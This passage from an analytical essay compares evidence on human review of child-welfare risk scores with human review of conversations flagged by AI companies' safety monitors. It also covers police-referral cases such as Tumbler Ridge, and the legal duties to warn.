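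The Allegheny fault also produced errors that were unusually easy for a person to correct, because the software had the wrong data and the screener had the right data. A conversation monitor could fail in a similar way if a bug made it read only the last 20 messages of a chat. Suppose it flags a detailed account of an ambush. A reviewer who opens the whole chat sees that the user began by asking for help with a war novel, and dismisses the flag. But if the user never mentioned the novel, the reviewer has only the same misleading text as the monitor. The Allegheny study is good evidence about the first situation but provides little evidence about the second.

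De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest that experience mattered, because many screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this and found no support for it. In reports without a mandatory label, a score that was too low raised the chance of screening in by 13.8 percentage points for senior screeners, 14.8 for juniors and 14.0 for temporary staff. These differences could easily be due to chance.

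This is good news for companies whose reviewers have never worked without flags, but it isn't conclusive. Allegheny's newer screeners practised on every sort of report and had experienced colleagues who could show them how to read a file. A review team that has only seen flagged conversations has no such colleagues and may have little sense of what ordinary conversations about violence look like.

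The last factor is that the AFST gave screeners a score without an explanation. The researchers think an explanation could have helped or hurt. If the screen had shown "earlier reports: 0", a screener who knew the family might have spotted the fault within days, or might have believed the zero and not opened the records. A model-written summary of a flagged conversation creates the same risk, because a reviewer might believe the summary and not read the conversation.

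### When the monitor and the reviewer make the same mistake

A second check works best when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In the earlier example of a million conversations, a reviewer cut the imaginary monitor's 1,000 or so false alarms to 50, but only because the example assumed their mistakes were unrelated.

The following formula gives the share of harmless conversations that both get wrong when their mistakes are related:

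share both get wrong = p × q + r × √(p × (1 − p) × q × (1 − q))

Here p is the monitor's error rate on harmless conversations (0.001), q is the reviewer's (0.05), and r is the correlation between their mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, r is 0, and it rises as they tend to make mistakes on the same conversations. When r is 0, the second term is zero, so both are wrong on 0.001 × 0.05 of harmless conversations, or 50 in a million. When r is 0.05, the second term adds about 344 in a million, for a total of 394.

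| Correlation between mistakes | False alarms left after review | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 13% |
| 0.02 | 188 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 394 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 739 | 1% |

The precision figures again assume that the reviewer keeps about 7 of the 9 real threats the monitor flagged. The monitor alone had a precision of 0.9%, so at a correlation of 0.10 the reviewer barely improves on it.

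When the correlation is 0.05, which would look negligible in most studies, the reviewer upholds 39% of the false alarms in the queue. The monitor's mistakes are so rare that even a slight tendency for the reviewer to share them outweighs the overlap we would expect by chance. The company would measure an error rate of 5% in every row of the table if it tested the same reviewer on randomly chosen harmless conversations. To learn how well review works, it has to test reviewers on the kind of harmless conversation that the monitor flags.

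Adding reviewers won't necessarily help, because they may all make the same mistake. For example, three people who read the same chapter of a thriller without knowing that it is fiction may all uphold the flag.

### What reviewers of flagged conversations never see

The two settings differ most in which cases reach a person. An Allegheny screener handles every hotline report and can investigate one that scores only 3. OpenAI says it detects users who are planning to harm others and then sends their conversations to a small team. If the monitor misses a plan, the team won't see the conversation unless a user or an outsider reports it.

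A reviewer who opens a conversation to check one flagged message may find a worse one nearby, but won't see the conversation unless the monitor has flagged something in it.

In Allegheny, 2,849 reports should have had the mandatory label, but the software displayed it on only 891. Staff still screened in about 77% of the 2,849, or roughly 2,200. If they had seen only labelled reports and had screened them in at the same rate, they would have opened about 690 of those investigations. The software fault would have prevented the other 1,500 or so, however carefully staff worked.

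Allegheny's screeners were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. A conversation that the monitor scores too low doesn't reach a reviewer's queue, so reviewers see only the conversations it scored highly. They may be better than screeners at correcting scores that are too high, because they see so many false alarms that dismissing one feels normal, but the Allegheny results give no reason to assume this.

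A fault that hides cases can also make the review process look healthy. Suppose a bug causes the imaginary monitor to lose two-thirds of its flags at random. The queue falls from 1,009 conversations to about 336, and the number of real threats in it falls from 9 to 3. Precision is still 0.9%, so the flags look no worse, and reviewers now have time to read them properly, but recall has dropped from 90% to 30%. An overstretched team, such as the one at OpenAI that the Pulitzer Center described, might well welcome the shorter queue. The company would discover the loss only if engineers noticed the bug, someone outside reported a threat, or people also read a sample of the conversations that the monitor had not flagged.

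## Whether scores with human review improve outcomes

Allegheny's screeners often made sensible decisions despite faulty scores, but families might still have been better off if the county had never bought the tool. To find out, researchers have to compare outcomes, such as whether children get hurt, with and without the scores.

The three arrangements to compare are a person deciding alone, the score deciding alone, and a person deciding with the score. Suppose people alone are right in 70 cases out of 100, the score alone in 80, and people with the score in 75. An agency that used to rely on people alone would see an improvement with the tool, but it would do even better if the score decided every case. Researchers call it "augmentation" when people with the score do better than people alone, and "synergy" when they also do better than the score alone. This example shows augmentation but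 not synergy.

Child-welfare trials mostly test whether a score improves human decisions, because agencies already had people making those decisions when they added the score. AI companies started with an automated monitor and added reviewers, so they also need to know whether the reviewers improve on the monitor. There is much less evidence on that question.

### The Larimer County trial

The most informative trial is Grimon and Mills's, which ran in Larimer County, Colorado, from November 2020 to March 2022. Their main analysis covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 hotline reports.

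Three or four teams of about six workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. After someone read the allegation aloud, a team member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. It showed each child's score from 1 to 20, with the highest most prominent, for a randomly chosen group of families, and nothing for the rest. The team then talked until everyone agreed. Families reported again stayed in the same group.

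As in Allegheny, the score estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years. It used the household's history but not the new allegation. Unlike Allegheny, the county set no defaults. Staff could ignore the tool without consequences, yet they recorded a score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

The main outcome was an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, emergencies, exposure to drugs and avoidable trips to the emergency room. Counting began 30 days after the report, so that check-ups prompted by an investigation wouldn't count as harm. Children in the score group were 0.05 standard deviations lower on the index (p = 0.046; chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time). For comparison, children whom the county placed in foster care during the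 trial were 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others.

Visits for injuries fell by 21%, or about 34 per 1,000 children. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 65 fewer visits per 1,000, so the true effect could be very small, and the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068).

The paper's January 2025 abstract gives a fall of 29%. This matches an estimate from 3,431 children that excludes those reported late in the trial, whose hospital visits could be counted for only a few months. The 21% estimate includes them, which probably dilutes the effect because any difference had less time to appear. It is still the safer figure, since the researchers use the full sample for their main results and had not registered the narrower one in advance.

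The largest effect was on the share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index, which was about 60% lower with the score (roughly 20 fewer children). This result is statistically strong (p = 0.004), but the researchers had not planned to test this outcome.

The researchers' plan left them many choices. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments, lists dozens of outcomes, from broken bones to vaccinations. The researchers added most of the detail on hospital visits in September 2022, six months after the trial ended but before they received the records, and they chose the combined index later. Several other ways of combining the visits give similar results, but an index that counts only whether a child had each kind of visit, not how many, shows a smaller fall that could easily be due to chance.

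An effect nearer the low end of the interval is easier to believe than a reduction of 34 injury visits per 1,000 children. The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, so any benefit had to come from choosing different families. If the score redirected 100 of the 300 investigations per 1,000 children, preventing 34 visits would mean preventing about one for every three redirected investigations. The average child without the score had only about 0.16 such visits, so those investigations would have to reach children at more than twice the average risk and prevent nearly all of their injuries. This could happen, since serious harm is concentrated in a few children.

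Rhema Vaithianathan's Centre for Social Data Analytics built the tool and ran the trial's randomisation. Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who also developed the AFST, led the wider research programme that supported the trial. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, and their main outcome used data from the state's hospital association. A coding mistake at the centre overwrote some families' assignments, so the researchers dropped 238 children. Another 80 switched into the score group partway through. Under the least favourable assumption about those 80, the fall in the index shrinks to 0.041 standard deviations (p = 0.10).

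### Why a score might help people who don't follow it

The teams investigated high-scoring families at nearly the same rate whether or not they could see the score, and this was also true at every other score. A useful tool could still produce this result. A team must consider the new allegation, and the law doesn't allow an investigation just because a family has a long history. Many high-scoring families had also been investigated recently.

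Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history, leaving more attention for what the caller had reported. Several findings fit this explanation:

- Among children whose reports the teams closed, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the score, which suggests that they left fewer endangered children uninvestigated. This result is borderline.
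- Investigators found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the score group and 6% in the other. They did not normally see the score.
- Notes from meetings with the score mentioned siblings or custody in 63% of cases, up from 59%. They also referred more often to what was new, urgent or in the past.

Almost all the benefit came from difficult cases. The score was associated with a substantial fall in harm in the reports where the notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear", about half of the total, but made no measurable difference in the rest. The same pattern appeared for discussions of 15 minutes or more and for children with a recent hospital visit.

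It is unclear how much the number itself contributed. Seeing any score, high or low, might have reminded teams to think about the family's past. If so, a simple checklist might have achieved some of the same gain, but the trial had no checklist group.

### Results for different groups

Without the score, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children experienced more harm than other children. The paper's introduction says that decisions made with the score halved these gaps. The estimates suggest that the gaps shrank, but none is precise enough to be conclusive on its own.

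| Group compared with other children | Children in the group | Estimated change in the harm gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 170 | −62% | 0.55 |
| Hispanic | 816 | −82% | 0.16 |
| Girls | 2,452 | −80% | 0.10 |
| Families receiving federal food assistance | 2,977 | −55% | 0.17 |

The evidence on who got investigated is also weak. Without the score, teams investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. With the score, the estimated gap was 13 points smaller, but the standard error was 11 points, so the reduction could easily be due to chance.

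Among children with below-median scores, the gap was 43 points without the score and about 2 points with it. This result rests on a small part of a sample with only 170 Black children, and the county's records gave no race for 29% of all the children. When the researchers filled in missing information from hospital records, the estimated reduction fell from 40 points to 22 and was no longer statistically significant. The preregistered analysis, which used the full range of scores instead of splitting them at the median, also gave no significant result.

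### Would the score have done better alone?

Colorado law prevented the researchers from letting the score decide, since some allegations require an investigation whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened, using the children whose teams had no score:

1. They ranked the children by score and marked the top 30% for investigation, to match the teams' actual rate.
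2. They compared these imaginary decisions with the real ones.
3. Where the two agreed, they used the child's real hospital record.
4. Where they disagreed, they made an assumption.

Teams investigated about 30% of children at every score, so for every 1,000 children, the four groups would be roughly as follows.

| | Score would investigate | Score would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | 90: real outcome | 210: assume the child would have been no worse off without an investigation |
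| Team did not investigate | 210: real outcome minus a guessed benefit from an investigation | 490: real outcome |

Both assumptions favour the score. The first is that the 210 investigations the score would have cancelled were useless. For the second, the researchers tried a range of possible benefits.

People using the score still did slightly better than this generous version of the score alone, unless an investigation reduces harm by more than a full standard deviation, which is implausibly large. The difference was not statistically significant, so the result is far from proof that people improved outcomes, but it gives no sign that they made them worse. For about four in ten children, the comparison relies on an assumption about what would have happened.

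A second calculation helps show when Allegheny's default for high scores might be useful. Among children who scored 20 and whose teams closed the report without seeing the score, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a rule requiring an investigation might have helped them. Among similar children whose teams could see the score, harm was only 0.1 standard deviations above average, so the same rule would have added little. The difference is uncertain (p = 0.07), but it suggests that a default is most useful when people would otherwise overlook the information behind it.

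### A different route to improvement in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, which covered 4,752 child-level reports over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and for a random selection of cases they saw a risk score alongside the usual records.

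With the score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services, and more of them entered foster care. Little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell overall, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

In Larimer County the teams chose better cases without favouring high scores, while in Northampton County the extra help and extra removals went to the children with the highest scores. The trials also tested different decisions. Larimer's teams chose which families to investigate, which resembles a reviewer deciding whether to keep or dismiss a flag. Northampton's supervisors chose where to direct more scrutiny, which is closer to senior staff deciding how far to take a case after the first review.

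The Northampton result is harder to interpret as a gain for children. A foster-care placement can save a child's life or break up a family needlessly, so more placements aren't necessarily good. The drop in later reports is encouraging, but neighbours and teachers have less reason to report parents whose child has left home. Allegheny County stopped using later reports as a prediction target partly because they are a poor measure of danger. Larimer's hospital records are better evidence, though the estimates are less certain than the headline result suggests.

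Northampton has used screening software built by one of the AFST's developers, so the two trials may not be independent tests of whether scores with human review improve outcomes. Nobody has yet repeated either trial with a tool from an unrelated team.

### Weaker and mixed results elsewhere

In an earlier trial in Douglas County, Colorado, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2022) tested whether seeing scores from a similar tool by the same developers changed which families caseworkers chose to investigate. They randomised by team and day, so a family could be in the control group after one report and in the score group after the next. Families with repeated reports were therefore more likely to receive a score at some point, which makes it hard to follow the effects on children over time. Grimon and Mills cite this trial when they note that people sometimes intervene more or deliberate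 for longer when they see a score, because they fear missing a case more than raising a false alarm. In the recorded Douglas County meetings, scores changed the decision on only two of 207 reports, which also gives little reason to expect a large effect on children's safety.

In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) looked for the effects of tools that score families during an investigation. He used more than a million investigations in 121 counties in eight states, matching cases from before and after each place adopted a tool. The most widely used tool flags any child with more than a 50% predicted chance of another maltreatment finding within 12 months. The caseworker then re-examines the evidence, and a supervisor independently reviews the file.

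After counties adopted risk-scoring tools, investigators confirmed maltreatment about 1% less often overall. Confirmations fell among Hispanic and Black children and among children at lower risk, and rose among high-risk children, many of them from families on public assistance. The tools were meant partly to reduce later confirmations of maltreatment, but they did not. Their effects varied by county.

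This is a reason not to assume that Larimer's result would appear wherever an agency buys a score, though it doesn't directly contradict that result. Counties did not adopt the tools at random, and other policies may have changed at the same time. The agency also decides which cases are confirmed, so a fall in confirmations could mean fewer mistaken findings or more overlooked abuse. Haim and Vaithianathan also found only modest, fading effects in their western county.

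Allegheny's before-and-after studies address other questions. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), two of whom developed the AFST, examines racial disparities. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), judges screeners' accuracy by what the agency did next and by whether screened-out children were soon reported again. Both measures are less direct evidence of harm than hospital records.

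### The general record of people working with AI

Most research on people working with AI comes from laboratories, and its results are less encouraging than Larimer's. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI help usually did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as spotting fake reviews.

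The average combines two different results. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. One explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are worse at it override good advice as readily as bad.

This finding is uncomfortable for companies that rely on reviewers. Models have improved greatly since the experiments, which date from 2020 to 2023. If a reasoning model now judges a long conversation better than a reviewer who has three minutes to read it, the false alarms the reviewer removes may not make up for the real threats they dismiss. There are still good reasons to have a person decide before a company calls the police, including accountability to the user, but human review doesn't necessarily make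 the decision more accurate.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists chest X-rays with or without an AI prediction, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses. The prediction did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the prediction too little weight, and they also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same image. Reviewers who read the same text that the monitor scored could easily make the second mistake, and feel more certain of a threat because the monitor flagged it too.

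*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge deciding alone, the judge with a risk assessment, and the algorithm alone. It analysed an experiment in an American court in which a judge making bail decisions received the assessment in randomly chosen cases. The assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the judge. The experiment covered only one judge, but it shows that a field trial with real stakes can also find no significant gain.

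*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that require such oversight. Drawing on results like these, Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security. Green warns that an agency can justify adopting a questionable tool because a person makes the final decision, then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to submit that evidence for public review before adopting a tool.

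The child-welfare evidence weakens the first part of this argument but supports the remedy. In Larimer County, people with a score seem to have done better than people without one, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that Allegheny's screeners often made up for scores that were too low. So human oversight can help. But nobody could have known this from a policy document promising human review, and the results from Douglas County and the 121 counties show how much the details matter. OpenAI says that trained staff assess flagged conversations, which might resemble any of these arrangements.

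### What a similar gain would require in conversation review

The reviewer would first need a score that distinguishes between the flagged cases. Larimer's scores covered the full range from 1 to 20, and children with higher scores had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. If nearly all the conversations in a reviewer's queue score between 95 and 99 out of 100, showing the scores would do very little to help the reviewer tell them apart.

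The score should also be based on something the reviewer hasn't already read. Larimer's tool summarised past information, and the team assessed the present allegation. The county's agency deliberately limited the tool's information, partly to remind workers that their own judgement mattered, and staff knew what it left out. A company could do the same by having one model flag the conversation and another score only the account's earlier activity. The reviewer would read the flagged conversation without help, then see whether the history made it more or less worrying. This would mean examining more of a user's private conversations, so it makes most sense after a first reviewer has found real cause for concern. It also wouldn't help with new accounts, which have no history to score.

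Time is a harder problem, because if a team of six spent 12 minutes on each of the earlier example's 1,009 flagged conversations, the time Douglas County's teams took, the review would take about 1,200 person-hours instead of 50. Using teams only for the 57 conversations left after a first review would take about 68 person-hours. A large company could staff that, and these are the difficult cases where Larimer's teams benefited most.

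It isn't certain that discussion itself helped, because every team in the trial discussed its cases, with or without a score, and Grimon and Mills couldn't reliably distinguish the effects of larger and smaller teams. They did observe that colleagues encouraged one another to keep using the tool. A group can also pressure someone who disagrees, so reviewers should probably record their own verdicts before they talk.

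Staff in Larimer County helped design the tool and could disagree with it freely. Allegheny's experience with counting overrides suggests that staff can easily lose this freedom. The freedom matters more in conversation review because most flags are wrong, and a reviewer who hesitates to dismiss them adds little to the monitor.

If choosing the right cases prevented injuries in Larimer County, it did so because an investigator could then visit the home, examine the child and arrange help. An AI company can close an account, warn a parent or call the police. Better review would reduce harm only if these responses work. Even if a company chose more accurately whom to ban, a dangerous person might remain just as dangerous after the ban.

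## What happens after a reviewer escalates

When a reviewer thinks a user may hurt someone, the company has to decide whether to tell outsiders. A ban only takes away a chatbot, but a police referral can bring armed officers to the user's home, and staying silent can leave a victim with no warning. A wrong decision to report or to stay silent therefore does more harm than a mistake at any earlier stage.

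### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

The earlier rule for choosing a threshold by risk can be written as a formula. Let p be the probability that the user will seriously harm someone unless the police step in, C_fp the cost of reporting a harmless user (a false positive) and C_fn the cost of not reporting a dangerous one (a false negative). The company should report the user when

p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn)

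Suppose a company decides that failing to report a real attacker is 49 times as bad as sending the police to a harmless person. It should then report any user whose chance of being an attacker is above 1 ÷ (1 + 49), or 2%. That includes users with a 5% chance, even though 95 of every 100 reports about such users will concern harmless people.

This assumes that a report prevents the harm. If the police could stop only one attack in five, the expected harm from not reporting a real threat would fall from 49 to 9.8, and the threshold for reporting would rise to about 9%. The company should then not report the 5% case. The right threshold therefore depends on what the police can do as well as on what the user wrote, and a company that doesn't follow up its referrals can't estimate how often the police can prevent an attack.

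People can accept the formula and still disagree widely about the harms to weigh in it. A false alarm may mean an awkward conversation on a doorstep in one place and weeks in jail in another. Reporting can also harm people who are never reported. If users learn that the police may read their chats, some will stop mentioning violent thoughts, including people whom a helpline might have helped. Some people would reject the formula altogether because they think a 2% chance of guilt never justifies reporting someone to the police.

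A harmless user suffers most of the damage from a false alarm, while a publicised miss brings the company lawsuits and bad press. If the company in the example counted only a tenth of the harm to the user, its threshold would fall from 2% to 0.2%.

### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an attacker carried out a mass shooting at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Wilkins, OpenAI's monitor had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations for human review months earlier. OpenAI has acknowledged that the conversations worried it enough to ban the account, but it did not tell the police. The Associated Press reported in February that the company had considered contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but judged that the activity did not meet its threshold for a police referral.

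British Columbia's government gives a more damaging account in a lawsuit it filed in a federal court in San Francisco in September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused. It argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's brief statement expressed sympathy and a commitment to working with governments and the police, but did not answer the allegations.

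Victims' families had already sued in late April, alleging that the company and its chatbot were complicit in the attack, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of their claims. It argues that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. Given that list, it may also argue that other institutions could have prevented the attack. The province's attorney general replies that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report.

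If the province is right, the monitoring and the review both worked, and the failure came when someone with more authority overruled the people who had read the conversation. A better classifier would not have prevented that. If OpenAI's staff applied the threshold and found the case below it, the threshold may have been too high or their estimate of the risk too low. Both may also have been reasonable. A company that reports only cases with an estimated risk above 2% will not report those at 1%, and about one in a hundred of those will turn out to be real.

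Outsiders can't choose between these explanations without reading the conversation and knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned whose owners never hurt anyone. OpenAI has published neither, and Weichel reported that OpenAI refused the province's request for the chat records. Wilkins wrote that the attacker had relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting, but outsiders can't check this without the records. The claim about the telephone call is also hard to test, because it depends on what the RCMP could lawfully have done with the information.

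OpenAI changed its rules quickly. It told Canada's AI minister in a letter in late February that it had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible and would now report the same account. Its April post on its procedures repeated the new criteria. In October, as Rijo reported, the company announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and would give users it believes are under 18 less practical information about weapons. These limits avoid the hardest part of the problem, which is predicting what a particular user will do, but they also restrict students and historians.

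### When companies did tell the police

Sheriff's deputies in Lee County, Florida, arrested a woman at her home in September 2026 after Anthropic reported her conversation with Claude. Constantin (2026), in *'You are never truly anonymous'*, recounts the events from the arrest report. On 26 September she allegedly wrote that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and the next day she allegedly wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitor detected the messages, and its reviewers read them and contacted law enforcement. Court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September, and the court set her arraignment for 2 November. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a "diary".

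A reviewer is unlikely to get much more warning from text than a named target and a new gun, so it is hard to fault Anthropic for reporting them. The woman's lawyers could still dispute whether she committed a crime, because the Florida statute covers written threats of a mass shooting that another person may be able to view, and a private chat with a machine may not qualify.

Another Florida case has reached sentencing. Asiae's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes a man whom OpenAI reported after he told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. His plan included places she often went. He received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring. A sentence is better evidence than an arrest that a report was justified, but it doesn't show whether he would have attacked her.

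The Brazilian case is much less settled. OpenAI reported a 36-year-old farmer to the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. Over about two months he had written messages to ChatGPT that the police read as a plan to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and take his own life. According to Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, the state police received the case on 16 June 2026 and arrested him on 19 June, one day before they expected him to act.

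The police held him for 54 days. A court then released him because the police investigation had taken too long and prosecutors had not charged him. It ordered him to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son and the boy's mother.

The head of the state's cybercrime police said the officers' findings at the property corroborated everything OpenAI had supplied. But Teletica's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) reports that the police were still waiting for tests on unidentified substances from the property. They were also examining the farmer's phone to see whether he had contacted a hired killer, as he had allegedly told ChatGPT. Brazilian law doesn't usually treat a plan as a crime until someone begins to carry it out. The farmer denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot.

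OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a reprint of the BBC's report. A criminal lawyer told the BBC that investigators need the whole exchange to see whether the chatbot merely responded or steered the conversation. According to Rijo, the man's lawyer made a similar objection. OpenAI did not explain to the BBC why it had left the replies out.

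The objection seems right whatever the man intended. If a chatbot has just offered to play a detective questioning a murderer, "I paid someone to do it" may be a line of dialogue. The same sentence in reply to "How was your day?" is much more alarming. An officer who sees only the user's half of the conversation can't tell the two cases apart.

OpenAI linked to a report of the Brazilian case to support its statement that police referrals help to disrupt violent plots. The case shows that a warning from a company in California can reach a rural police force in time to matter, but it is not yet clear that there was a plot to disrupt.

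### The pressure after a publicised miss

Journalists and courts can trace an attack back to a conversation that a company ignored. Needless police visits seldom attract the same attention. A company that learns mainly from public criticism will therefore keep lowering its threshold for contacting the police, even if the original threshold was sound.

Child-welfare agencies have long worked under this pressure. In November 2008 a criminal trial in London drew national attention to the death of a toddler whom social workers and doctors had seen many times. Cafcass, which represents children in England's family courts, recorded about 6,500 applications for care orders in the year to March 2009 and about 8,800 the next year, a rise of more than a third. A care order gives a local authority responsibility for a child and often leads to the child's removal from home.

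Part of the rise may have been a rebound, because new court procedures and higher fees had discouraged applications earlier in 2008. The court guardians whom Cafcass surveyed thought most of the applications were justified, so some social workers had probably been waiting too long to apply. But agencies learned nothing new from the trial about the thousands of other families. If they treated similar families differently before and after the trial, they were making the wrong decision in at least one period.

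OpenAI's new criteria after Tumbler Ridge could likewise be a correction or an overreaction. Its published total of police referrals doesn't show which without an earlier figure for comparison. An AI company can contact the police without anyone's permission, whereas an English social worker who wants to remove a child also has to persuade a court, which limits how far a frightened agency can go.

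### What investigators know when they arrive

Allegheny's investigators never see a family's AFST score. This may withhold useful information from them, but it prevents a high score from biasing how they interpret what they see in the home.

Police officers do not have this protection. OpenAI's test for a police referral is an imminent and credible risk to others, so officers can infer from any referral that the company's staff think the user meets it. In the Brazilian case, the warning passed through the FBI and the justice ministry before it reached the state police. A warning can seem more authoritative after each step even if no one has added evidence. Officers also have a strong reason to defer to a warning, because the public will blame them if they dismiss one that proves correct.

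No published study has tested how much police officers defer to an AI company's judgement. The recordings and observations from child-welfare offices give some reason for concern. Staff there sometimes followed scores against their own judgement, and officers know much less about how a conversation monitor works than those staff knew about their tool.

Companies couldn't copy Allegheny's rule completely, because officers have to know why they are visiting someone. But a referral could leave out the severity score and the reviewer's conclusion, and include only the alarming messages, the chatbot's replies, enough of the surrounding conversation to make sense of them, and a note of what the company doesn't know. The police would still need to know how urgent the case was, so the company might give its judgement of the urgency to the person assigning officers and only the record to the officers.

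Sharing the fuller record would expose more of the user's private conversation than a short summary would. For someone facing arrest, that is probably worth the loss of privacy, particularly if the summary leaves out parts that would clear them.

### Notice and appeal

OpenAI (2026) has published rules for government requests for user data. American authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to obtain the content of a conversation, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. OpenAI promises to tell users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids this or doing so would be dangerous or counterproductive. If a legal ban on telling users expires, it tells them afterwards.

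Those rules apply when a government asks for information. They don't guarantee that a user will be notified when OpenAI contacts the police on its own initiative, as it did in Brazil. Telling a user in advance would often be reckless, because someone planning an attack might act sooner. There is less reason to keep the referral secret months later, after the police have closed the case, and a user who never learns of it can't correct errors in it.

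Appeals have a similar gap. A successful appeal can restore a banned account, but it can't undo a police visit, and OpenAI's description of the process doesn't mention sending the police a correction. People whom the police question and then leave alone may be the clearest cases of false alarms, but they have no court hearing where they can challenge the evidence, as they would if they were charged.

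Families in Allegheny County have more protection in some respects. They know the agency is investigating them, and they get a court hearing if it removes a child, although in an emergency the hearing may come up to 72 hours afterward. But they can't contest the score. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that the county did not let families or their lawyers see it.

### The harm of a needless visit

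A visit can do damage even if the authorities quickly lose interest. Particle.news' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg*, a brief news summary, reports that a French tactical police unit arrested a 37-year-old man in April 2026. He had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent, and the FBI had alerted France. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had done nothing beyond asking an AI questions. It is unclear whether OpenAI reported him. The lack of a weapon doesn't prove that he was harmless, but an armed raid is a severe way to check whether someone is dangerous.

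Police welfare checks, which are visits to see whether someone is safe, are most dangerous for people in a mental-health crisis. In the United States, about one in five people in the Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings had shown signs of mental illness. Most checks end peacefully, and this figure isn't the risk of a single check, but it does mean that a company can't treat them as risk-free.

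Fear of investigation also changes what people are willing to disclose. For *Concealment and Constraint*, Fong (2019) interviewed 83 low-income mothers in Providence, Rhode Island, about child protective services. The mothers still took their children to doctors and schools, but many concealed hardships or problems at home because they feared a report. Some of them hid difficulties they needed help with. Chatbot users can conceal things more easily, since they can switch to another service or say nothing.

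In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran seven workshops with 35 people who had been through the child-welfare system or worked in it, and asked what they wanted. Participants worried that predictive models would perpetuate or worsen existing problems. They proposed using data to support families, and some of their suggestions needed little or no technology. The sample wasn't representative, so we can't tell from the workshops how common these views are. But they do suggest that families object to more than inaccurate scores. Even if the score were perfectly accurate, a struggling parent who needed childcare would still face an investigation.

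The closest equivalents for an AI company are a helpline message, a calmer reply from the chatbot or a notice to a contact the user has chosen. These are less intrusive than a police visit, and mistakes usually do less harm. Notifying parents is riskier than it looks, though, because if a teenager's distress comes from violence at home, the company may be alerting the person responsible. A child-welfare investigator is trained to spot that situation, but the company's reviewer knows only what the teenager wrote.

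### Legal duties to warn

American federal law mostly lets companies decide whether to report threats. Under the Stored Communications Act, a covered provider may give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it. It is not settled how far the Act applies to chatbot conversations. Federal law does require providers to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, but it doesn't require them to search for it.

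The best-known duty to protect strangers comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). The California Supreme Court held that therapists who know, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Other states have adopted versions of the rule, some of which allow therapists to give a warning but don't require it.

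A therapist has met and assessed the patient, but most ChatGPT users never have any contact with OpenAI's staff. An AI company's position becomes more like a therapist's once a trained reviewer has read a conversation and concluded that its author may kill someone. But a duty that began only then would give companies a reason to review fewer conversations, since they couldn't be liable for what nobody had read.

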